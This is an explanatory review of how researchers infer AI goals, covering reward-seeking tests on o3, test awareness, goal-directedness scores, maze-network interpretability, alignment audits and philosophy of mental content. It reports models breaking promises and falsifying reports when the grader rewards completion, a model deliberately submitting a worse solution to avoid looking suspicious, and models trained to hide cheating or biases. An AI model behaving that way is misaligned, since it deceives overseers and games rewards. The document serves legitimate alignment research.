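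One objection is that training rarely produces the best possible behaviour, so motives that earn slightly less reward could also survive, and the motive the developers intended might be one of them. Redwood Research accepts that some techniques could bring the intended motive close to the maximum reward. One is inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for an unwanted behaviour during training, so that a model that does it is still following instructions.

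Another objection is that selection by reward may not be the main influence on a capable system's motives. A model might reflect on its goals and revise them, or acquire new ones after release through memory and contact with other models. Similarly, human motives depend heavily on culture as well as natural selection, so an account based only on natural selection would leave much of human behaviour unexplained.

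### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A grader is the program that scores a model's answers during training. When the grader rewards what users and developers want, a model that seeks reward behaves like one that tries to serve them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated these goals by changing what models believed about the grader.

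Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a feature of computer code that has no right answer, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression.
2. Train one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos, according to which the grader prefers compact expressions and users prefer loops.
3. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
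4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, and subtract the second copy's rate of compact expressions from the first copy's.

If the first copy writes compact expressions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in favour of the grader. A model that always wrote loops out of habit would have a gap of zero, and one that served users would have a negative gap.

Reversing the preferences matters because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. In early trials, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about one party at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law required compact expressions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote compact expressions. The model can't make that inference when it knows the two parties want opposite things.

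To check the method, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They also tried it on a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The change was much smaller in a second cheating model, which fits Redwood Research's view that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

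The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions on average sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. Their preferences between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little.

The researchers then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it couldn't complete its task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The models broke their promise this often:

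| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that valued honesty for its own sake, or one that always completed its task, should have behaved about the same in both conditions. But the late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

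These results come from unfinished versions of one model, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. An unnoticed difference between the documents about the grader and the other documents might also have influenced the models. The result is strong evidence against a patchwork of habits that ignores the grader, at least in these tasks. But it doesn't distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer, because a schemer would also follow the grader while that helped it survive training. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking.

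### When a model recognises the test

A simpler experiment would state the grader's preference in the prompt. In one example, a user asks for an odd number, while stray text in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. A late version of o3 answered 4. But a model may realise that such a conflict is a test, which gives it a reason to do what it thinks the tester wants. Højmark and colleagues describe one model that sided with users because it expected graders to reward that, and another that treated the stated preference as a trap. For this reason, they trained the beliefs into models instead of stating them in the prompt.

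A test is weaker when the model recognises it, because both goals then lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a model that serves users sides with them in 90% of runs, while a reward-seeker that doesn't suspect a test does so in 20%. Siding with the user is then 4.5 times as likely from the first model as from the second. If the reward-seeker recognises half of the tests and always sides with users in those, its overall rate rises to 60%, and the ratio falls to 1.5. If it recognises every test, it always sides with users, so a run does little to distinguish the two models.

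Højmark and colleagues do not report how often current models recognise tests, which would show how serious this is. Their closest figures concern awareness of graders. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of these actions came without any written reasoning about graders. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs of such awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

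These figures show that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal everything it takes into account. They don't measure how often models recognise tests, because a model can know that its answer will be scored without suspecting that the whole situation is artificial. Models may also adjust their behaviour to avoid suspicion. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

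Training the beliefs into a model removes the most obvious clue that it is being tested, and the researchers found no clear case of a model doubting what it had learned from the documents. The tasks may still look like tests. This matters less here than in an ordinary test of honesty, because a reward-seeker that recognised the broken-promise task as a test would still have to decide what the grader rewards, and the documents had changed its beliefs about that. But a model that guessed the researchers were measuring reward-seeking could try to hide that motive.

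Redwood Research's proposal to tell the model openly that it is in a test has a different weakness, because it works only if the model believes the offer. A reward-seeker might expect developers to interrupt it as soon as it raised its reward, and then train it not to do so again. Developers could try to earn a reputation for honesty with their models. If they instead train against whatever the test reveals, the model may learn only that such offers are false, and turn them down while still wanting the reward.

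## Evidence from causal structure and from inside the system

When a model recognises a test, its behaviour may no longer show which goal it has. Researchers have also looked for evidence in how a system's policy would change if its actions had different effects, and in the signals inside the system.

### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) treat agents as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions had different effects. A firm qualifies, because it would charge different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe doesn't, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

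Their main example is a mouse on ice, standing in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so heading right gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left with probability 0.3. If the mouse learned that it now slipped 75% of the time, it should switch to heading left. It should also switch if the cheese were usually on the left.

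The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, so an observer might think it cares about which square it reaches. An experimenter can check this by cutting the link between the square and the cheese, so that the mouse gets cheese equally often wherever it ends up. A mouse that wants cheese then stops adapting to the ice, while one that wants to be on the right-hand square continues to adapt.

In CoinRun, one could cut two links in turn. In the first change, the character can't pick up the coin, but receives it after 20 seconds whatever it has done. In the second, the coin works normally, but the end wall stays out of reach for 20 seconds and then slides up to the character, wherever it stands. If running takes a little effort and the agent knows about each change, the two goals predict:

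| Change | Agent that pursues the coin | Agent that pursues the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | runs right | runs right |
| Coin arrives whatever the agent does | stays put | runs right |
| End arrives whatever the agent does | runs to the coin | stays put |

It is hard to let the agent know about either change. A CoinRun network stops learning when training ends, and nothing on the screen would reveal the change at first, so the network would start running right in every row, whatever its goal. Kenton and colleagues accept that a frozen network is generally not an agent by their definition. Nor is a thermostat, which would keep turning the heater on when the room got cold even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count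 as an agent.

Retraining the network after each change would identify the goal that training rewards, which may differ from the goal the original network learned. Suppose training rewards getting the coin. If the network gets the coin whatever it does, retraining doesn't favour running right. If it reaches the end of the level whatever it does, it still learns to fetch the coin. The test then identifies the coin as the target, which is correct for the training process but not for the network that Langosco and colleagues trained, which ran past coins. A test that allows retraining can therefore miss goal misgeneralization, while a test that doesn't may find no goal at all. Language models may avoid this dilemma because experimenters can describe a change to them in words, though the model has to believe the description.

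Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under five assumptions. Two of these are that the agent responds as well as possible to every change and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way.

The answer also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the variables include the character's position but not the coin, the procedure labels the position as the goal. How the experimenter divides up the system matters too. Kenton and colleagues treat an actor and its critic as two agents with different goals, which suits CoinRun, where the two seemed to have learned different proxies. A diagram that treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly suggest that the system wasn't trying to influence its reward.

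### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a goal predicts what a system does. Their score compares those predictions with random guessing. For a single decision with n possible actions, it is

*max over β of the average of [log π_β(a) − log(1/n)]*,

where a is the action the system takes, and π_β(a) is the probability that an agent with the goal would take it. The number β sets how reliably that agent picks better actions. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. Fitting β means that an agent doesn't have to be perfect to count as pursuing a goal.

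Suppose a mouse sees cheese on the left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best-fitting prediction also gives that move a probability of 80%, so its average log probability is −0.50. Random guessing averages −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

Goals that coincide get the same score. In the following illustration, the end of the level is always on the right, and an agent that can go left or right always goes right:

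| Where the coin lies | Score for "reach the end" | Score for "reach the coin" |
|---|---|---|
| Always at the end | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| On the right in half the levels, on the left in the rest | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always on the left | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the last row, "reach the coin" scores highly even though the agent never gets the coin. The agent avoids the coin so reliably that the coin predicts its behaviour perfectly, and the score is the same whether an agent does as well as possible or as badly as possible at a goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that gives a negative score to anything worse than random behaviour. That would rule out "reach the coin" here, but not "avoid the coin", which coincides with "reach the end".

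Narrow goals can also score higher than the reward function an agent was built to maximise. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region of a small grid world from one square to as many as four. The best policy's score for reaching the region fell, because reaching a large region is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that rewarded only those squares scored higher.

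If an agent's decisions can affect a later outcome only through certain intermediate variables, the score for those variables is at least as high as the score for the outcome. An agent directed at next week's state of the world must therefore look at least as directed at tomorrow's. This helps detect long-term goals early, but it also means that a higher score for the intermediate variables doesn't show that the agent values them for their own sake. At the extreme, any policy that never acts at random gets the maximum score for its own actions if every possible utility function over those actions is allowed, so MacDermott and colleagues say it wouldn't be very informative to score a language model on the text it writes.

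The score only describes behaviour in the situations that occur. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, and that understanding a network's algorithm might show which variables it pursues. In 2024, they thought methods for understanding these algorithms were still at an early stage.

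### Finding the cheese inside a maze network

Mini and colleagues had already looked inside one small network, the 3.5-million-parameter maze agent that went sometimes to the cheese and sometimes toward the corner. About halfway through, the network represents the maze in 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers called activations. The researchers looked at pictures of these grids and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was.

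They tested these channels by replacing their activations with activations from a different maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choice mainly through the cheese's location, though they also carry other information that affects it.

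A broader comparison gave weaker support. Averaged over all the open squares of 30 mazes, the replacement changed the agent's move probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese's location was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The difference is in the expected direction, but smaller than it would be if the original 11 channels only tracked cheese.

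The researchers then tried to redirect the agent by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value, and the agent often headed for the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they removed the cheese, chose a target square, and calculated the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of taking each correct step toward it. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. These figures are per-step probabilities, not success rates for whole paths. An agent that took each correct step with probability 0.65 would complete a ten-step path without a mistake only about 1% of the time.

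Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also track cheese. Targets far from the path to the top-right corner were harder to reach.

In another experiment, the researchers calculated how the agent's activations differed with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted that difference while the agent was running. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese. In most of the mazes they examined, it behaved as if the cheese were hidden. An agent that can't see the cheese and one that doesn't want it would both walk past it, so even a successful edit leaves it unclear whether the agent's perception or its desire changed.

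The study does give some support to one assumption behind perturbation tests, that the agent still recognises the object after someone moves it. The channels tracked the cheese even outside the corner region where it always lay in training, so when the agent ignores the cheese, a general inability to recognise it in new places is unlikely to be the reason.

### From representing something to aiming at it

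Researchers often use probes, small programs trained to read some property from a network's activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used probes on a language model moving through a grid world. The probes recovered a rough map, including approximate positions for the agent and its goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map. When the model reasoned in writing, its activations held less information about the map and more about the next move.

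A probe can read information from a network even if the network never uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. One unit computes the sum of the first two, another computes the sum of all three, and a third copies the last number. The output depends only on the unit that sums all three. If the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe could read the 5 perfectly from the first unit, but changing that 5 to 50 would leave the output at 9.

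Probes are also vulnerable to coincidences in their own training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that a probe for parts of speech may instead detect how common a word is, because the two are correlated. Similarly, if the coin is at the end of every level, a probe trained to find coins may detect the end of the level instead.

Changing a network's activations shows whether it uses the information in them. Amnesic probing, for example, removes a property from the activations and measures how the network's behaviour changes. As *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts, Elazar and colleagues concluded in 2021 that a probe's performance doesn't correlate with the property's importance to the task. As a control, they removed an equal amount of the activations at random.

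*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap in a probe for whether a language model was being truthful or deceptive. The paper used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that are easier to interpret. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output reversed the model's answers much more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

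The mismatch can also go the other way. In image networks that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found parts in the middle layers that changed the answer when swapped, although probes could recover little about the count from them. Such a part may only be passing on an intermediate signal, so intervention alone doesn't show what it represents. Intervention also can't show which of two properties the network relies on if removing either one has the same effect on behaviour, a problem *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls the Rashomon effect.

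A representation can drive behaviour without being a goal. A CoinRun agent has to represent pits to jump over them. If an experimenter moved its internal signal for a pit, the agent would jump in a different place, but this would not show that it was aiming for the pit. If a signal does mark a goal, the agent should head for wherever the signal is placed, from different starting points and around obstacles. The maze edits provide some evidence of this, since the agent often found its way to the edited location.

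Two targets can also share one representation. Suppose a CoinRun network has a signal that marks the last column, where the coin and the end wall always appeared together. If an experimenter moves the signal to column 4 and the agent stops there, that is good evidence that the agent goes wherever the signal is. But the signal could represent either the coin or the end wall, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two goals.

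To test whether the internal signal tracks the coin or the wall, the experimenter could show the network an image with the coin in column 4 and the wall in column 10 and see where the signal appears. This test still needs a case that distinguishes the two goals, but the agent doesn't have to act in it. If the signal appears in column 4 and the agent goes wherever the signal is, we can predict that it will go for the coin. If the signal appears in both columns or in neither, the two goals may never have been separate in the network.

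### Audits for hidden behaviour

In the examples so far, the candidate goals were known in advance. In an alignment audit, investigators have to discover what a model has learned. Marks and colleagues staged one in 2025, after training a language model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. Three of the four human teams detected it. People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator instead in *AuditBench*.

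Researchers trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every version not to admit to it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

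| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many invented user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words were fixed in advance | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to produce many different prompts and collected the responses, without looking inside the model being investigated. Five tools that read or changed activations helped on average with one type of model, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. They made results slightly worse for models with the stronger training. Steering toward honesty worsened results partly because models admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then followed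 false leads.

Internal evidence was most useful for deciding what to ask. One version of the model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the investigator then questioned the model about AI policy until it noticed the bias. However, with two of the prompting tools, the investigator found the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

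An investigator can have a relevant clue and still miss the behaviour. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. The autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the same clue.

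These audits show more about finding unusual behaviour than about identifying goals. Flattery may serve several goals, so an auditor who correctly guesses "flatters users" still doesn't know which goal is behind it. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, because narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually readable traces.

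Newer tools are trained to put a model's internal information into words. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that trains language models to report behaviours they have learned, and reports that it outperformed all earlier tools on AuditBench. But training can also make such tools less reliable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Further training on models that were hiding a secret word could give these readers blind spots for particular concepts instead of making them better at finding them. As with the reporter in the diamond vault, a tool that answers correctly on training cases may still be wrong on the cases that matter.

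### Can internal evidence settle the question?

Internal evidence could reveal some goals before any behavioural test did. If researchers found a circuit that switched an agent's goal under a purple sky, they could learn about the exception without testing that colour. Failing to find such a circuit would be much weaker evidence that none exists. The 11 channels that Mini and colleagues identified were only part of what tracked the cheese, even though the network was small and the researchers understood its task well.

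Looking inside the system could also help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem that many pairs of planner and reward function fit the same behaviour. If a network computed a value for each possible outcome and then chose the action with the highest value, that would be a reason to prefer the ordinary description, in which the agent seeks reward, to one in which it plans to minimise its reward. This evidence wouldn't be decisive, because a critic could call the values penalties and say that the network seeks the largest penalty. And a network that maps images straight to moves may have no separate part that represents values.

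In the harder cases, researchers understand the mechanism but still disagree about the target. They might know exactly which pixels activate a signal and how that signal steers the agent, and so be able to predict every move. They would still need a theory of what makes an internal state about one thing and not another to decide whether the signal is about the coin, the end of the level or just a patterned edge.

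## Is there always one true target?

Philosophers have long argued about what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another, and their usual example is a frog. The frog shoots out its tongue when something small, dark and moving crosses its view. In a pond, that is usually a fly, which is food for the frog, but the frog snaps just as readily at a pellet flicked past it. The frog might be aiming at flies, at food, or at small dark moving things.

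The dispute over the frog's target continues even though everyone knows the result of the pellet case, which looks like a distinguishing one. The frog succeeded if it aims at small dark moving things, but made a mistake if it aims at flies or food. When the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, experimenters could at least ask whether it was able to recognise a coin in a new place. The frog plainly can't tell the pellet from a fly by sight, so the question is whether it can still be aiming at flies.

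### Which property, and how far out

Flies, food and small dark moving things coincide in the pond, so it is unclear which property matters. It is also unclear how far along the causal chain the target lies. A fly reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image makes nerve cells fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* raises this second problem for a person looking at a dog, whose thought could be about the dog or its image on the retina. The thermostat had the second problem with the room's temperature and the sensor's reading. It can also have the first, because the temperatures of the hall and the house may coincide if the doors are always open.

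Frogs snap because snapping fed their ancestors, but the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this history couldn't settle what the snapping is aimed at. In *Fodor Against Darwinism*, he points out that selection for catching flies is not the same as selection for catching "ambient black nuisances", even if all the black nuisances around are flies and frogs that caught either would have eaten the same meals.

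Fodor thought that such properties could be separated. In a reply that the writer Steven Poole quotes on his blog, Fodor discusses bears that are white and also match their surroundings. An experimenter could separate the two properties by putting the bears somewhere orange. Fodor objected that the theory of natural selection doesn't itself distinguish them.

The problem remains even when the properties don't always coincide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin. The haemoglobin helped them take up oxygen, so they could climb to richer pasture, eat better and resist disease. Selection favoured it for all of these effects. Similarly, the frog's detector responds to small dark things, which helps the frog catch them and so feeds it. In both cases, "whatever evolution favoured"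 doesn't pick out a single step.

### What the signal is for

Ruth Millikan looks at the part of the system that uses the signal. In the frog, this is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. It exists because it fed the frog's ancestors when the signal coincided with food. The signal therefore means that food is present, and snapping at a pellet is a mistake. The same reasoning makes the target the food itself, rather than light or an image on the retina, because neither of those would have fed a frog.

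If a designer's choices count as a kind of selection, the same reasoning applies to the thermostat. The heater uses the sensor's reading to keep the room warm, so the target is the room's temperature. A thermostat in sunlight therefore misses its target, even though it holds its reading nearly constant. Powers's test identified the reading as the controlled variable, but the two answers don't have to conflict, because Powers asked what the device keeps steady and Millikan asks what it is for.

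One objection is that this makes the frog's target far too specific. A fly was no use to the frog's ancestors if the fly was diseased or a crow was nearby, so the target might be "uninfected food with no crow around". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system can't have the function of signalling that infections and crows are absent unless it gets some information about them, and nothing that reaches the eye provides it. Critics dispute whether this reply works.

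Paul Pietroski invented a creature called the kimu to raise a different objection. Kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. The kimu with the mutation enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to watch the sun rise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means "no snorf here". Yet a kimu with the mutation may never have seen a snorf, and it would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them.

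The flag is a perturbation test, and its result seems to favour red. Millikan accepts that her theory gives the other answer. Carolyn Price defends that answer by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. That may be true, but the kimu doesn't seem to have that reason.

David Papineau starts with desires, which he thinks aim at the effect for which selection favoured them. A belief is then true under whatever condition guarantees that acting on it will satisfy the desire. If a desire for food and some belief together send someone to the fridge, the belief is that the fridge contains food. Selection can work through learning as well as evolution, so a desire can also aim at what recently rewarded the person.

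The antelope problem arises again here, because a desire for food leads to eating, then to nutrients in the blood, then to survival. Papineau answers that the target is the most immediate effect at the level where the desire is treated as one unanalysed part of the whole system. For a thermostat, this would probably be switching the heater on when the room is cold, rather than keeping the household comfortable. Philosophers disagree about whether this rule always leaves only one effect.

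Papineau used to doubt that an animal without beliefs and desires, such as a frog, had any determinate target. In 2016 he extended his theory to simpler animals, so that a signal's content is the condition under which the behaviour it triggers fulfils its function.

All these theories make the target depend on history, so they have the odd consequence that an accidental copy of a frog would catch flies without aiming at anything. Donald Davidson imagined a similar case, "Swampman", an exact physical copy of himself that forms by accident when particles collide. Swampman talks as Davidson would, but these theories imply that it has no beliefs or desires, because it has no evolutionary past and has learned nothing.

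Millikan and Karen Neander reply that intuitions about such cases can be wrong. People in 1700 could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but no such water could have existed, because water is H₂O. Having a target might likewise turn out to consist in having a certain history. If so, no test on the frog alone could establish its target, because the accidental copy, which lacks that history, would pass the same test.

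### What the eye responds to

Neander's own theory gives a different answer for the frog. On her theory, a signal's meaning depends on which features the visual system was selected for responding to. The frog's system can't have been selected for responding to nutritional value, because it doesn't respond to it. It responds to small, dark, moving things, so the signal means that one is present, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly.

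To determine whether the signal is about the object or the light coming from it, Neander adds a condition about means. The visual system responds to light from the fly as a means of responding to the fly, not the other way round, so the signal is about the object. Some critics doubt that this condition is consistent with the rest of her theory. Others have defended it or proposed changes to it.

Even if snapping at the pellet is no mistake, the frog can still make mistakes. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. Neander can count these snaps as errors because hands and limbs aren't small dark moving things. Her theory also fits the science of vision, which generally assumes that animals detect the surface features of objects before anything deeper.

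Neander and Millikan would probably agree about the thermostat. Its sensor responds to its own temperature in order to respond to the room's, which is also the temperature the heater is there to maintain. They disagree about the frog because its eye detects something other than what the frog needs to eat.

### Learning new signs of the same thing

Fred Dretske illustrated the problem of distance with ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them pull them toward magnetic north, which in their part of the ocean leads down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The magnets are wrong if their job is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but correct if their job is to indicate the local magnetic field.

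Giving the bacteria a second route wouldn't settle what their signal means. If they also had light sensors, one could say that the signal meant "magnetic north or dim light". In 1986, Dretske therefore required that the system be able to learn any number of new signs of the same thing, so that there would be no fixed list of nearer causes for the signal to stand for instead.

A thermostat with three sensors fails this requirement because its list of readings is fixed. A thermostat that could learn that frost on the window or coats on the residents meant a cold room would come closer to meeting it. By this standard, the frog's snap has no determinate target if it depends on one inborn kind of detector.

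The requirement seems too strong, because it rules out perceptions that animals are born with. Dretske later appeared to drop it as a general condition, though he kept a role for learning in explaining behaviour. It may also be too weak. An animal has learned only a limited number of signs at any moment, and a critic could say that its signal stands for the presence of any one of them, with the list growing as the animal learns. Dretske's defender can answer that the animal adds a sign only because that sign occurs with the same distant thing as the others.

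### Which link depends on which

Fodor wanted a theory that didn't depend on history. Lancaster University's *Fodor*, a set of course notes, uses cows to explain the problem. A thought can be about cows even if other things, such as a horse on a dark night, sometimes cause it. Fodor's solution is asymmetric dependence, which means that horses cause the thought only because cows do, and not the reverse. If cows stopped causing the thought, horses would stop too, but cows would still cause it if better lighting stopped horses from doing so.

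This claim is about interventions, so testing it means breaking each causal link from outside and checking whether the other survives. If flies became large and white, they would no longer make the frog snap, but other small dark moving things still would. If the frog's eye stopped responding to small dark moving things, flies would no longer have any effect either. The link from flies therefore depends on the link from small dark moving things, but not the reverse, so the theory seems to support small dark moving things as the target.

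For the one-sensor thermostat, the test gives a less welcome answer, because it points to the sensor's reading as the target rather than the room's temperature. If someone packs the sensor in foam, the room's temperature stops affecting the heater, but warming the sensor still does. If someone cuts the sensor's wire, neither the room's temperature nor the sensor's affects the heater. With several sensors, no single reading is essential, but the test may still point to their median.

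The result can also depend on how someone breaks the link between flies and the frog's response. If the flies are painted white, the frog still responds to pellets, but damaging its eye so that it can't see flies would probably stop it responding to pellets too. Fodor needs a reason to count one of these changes as the relevant one.

*Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* makes a more basic criticism. It argues that one has to check whether the laws governing a real thinker's symbols depend on each other in the way Fodor's theory requires. Fodor held that he only had to describe conditions under which a symbol would have a particular meaning, so he could consider imaginary cases in which those conditions hold. An experimenter could at least attempt this check with a frog, but it is much harder to stop cows from causing thoughts of cows without changing anything else about the thinker.

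### Dennett's thermostat

All of these theories look for something that makes one description of the target correct. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, denies that there is anything to find beyond the interpretation that best predicts what the system does. His "intentional strategy" is to treat the system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. On his view, to have a belief is to be a system whose best interpretation includes that belief.

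This still rules out some interpretations. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it wants to remain at the centre of the civilised world, but we already knew that it would stay put, so the interpretation adds nothing. We can choose whether to adopt the strategy, but how well it works is an objective fact. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle in a stockbroker's body would still miss something real if they didn't see that many different movements amount to ordering the same shares.

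Two interpretations may fit the behaviour about equally well, and better than any others. In that case, there is no further fact about which is right. Dennett thinks this hardly ever matters for people, and he uses a thermostat to show why.

An ordinary thermostat has no concept of a room or a boiler, even though it seems to believe that the room is too cold and that it should turn on the boiler. The same mechanism, connected to other parts, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. We can attribute to it only something like "the A is too F, so do K".

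Suppose we give the machine an eye that can recognise shivering people, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. It learns enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is probably cold in December. It also chooses the fuel, finds the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to imagine this machine running a train. Fewer and fewer interpretations fit, until only one is left in practice, although others always remain possible in principle.

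Dennett compares this to breaking a code. If each letter stands for another, the message XQX could mean "did", "eye" or "pop". With a whole page of text, two unrelated readings are very unlikely to both make sense.

The frog is near the simple end of this scale, and Dennett has said elsewhere that indeterminacy in such cases is no problem. The enriched thermostat also gives a reason to expect less indeterminacy in more capable systems. But making a machine more complex helps only if the new parts connect it to the world in ways that separate the interpretations. An eye that could see only the thermostat's own dial would not connect it to the room. And if every sign the machine can use indicates both the hall's temperature and the whole house's, adding more such signs doesn't separate those two interpretations.

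In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett objects to crediting simple thermostats with beliefs. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. We can group them by referring to what the animal wants. A thermostat doesn't need this kind of explanation, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. Dennett could reply that this is a difference of degree, since the enriched thermostat would need the same kind of explanation as the animal.

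### Addition and quaddition

An argument Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein challenges even the idea that a person has one determinate target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) illustrates it with a sum. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic says that, to go on as before, you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you always meant quaddition, which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise.

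The suggestion is absurd, but it fits every sum you have done. Goodman's "grue" concerned what past observations show about the future. Kripke's sceptic instead asks what made it true that you meant addition, and allows you perfect memory and complete knowledge of your own mind and behaviour. You might answer that you were following an instruction, such as "count out both numbers together". The sceptic then asks what made "count" mean counting and not a similar operation that changes at 57.

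A natural reply is that you were disposed to say 125, whether or not anyone had asked. The sceptic has three answers to this dispositionalist reply:

1. Dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before reading them, so you have no disposition to add them. Quaddition could differ from addition only for those.
2. People are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If dispositions settled what she meant, she would be right.
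3. Dispositions determine what you would say, while meaning addition determines what you should say.

Simon Blackburn compares the finite adder's dispositions to a glass's fragility. No glass could survive a trip to Alpha Centauri, but a glass is still disposed to break there if struck. In the same way, your dispositions for small numbers might extend to large ones. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass would be the same kind of object on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person who could add those large numbers might need a brain the size of the universe, so what such a being would say isn't a fact about you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* clarifies that the objection is that these extended dispositions don't exist, not that they are unknown.

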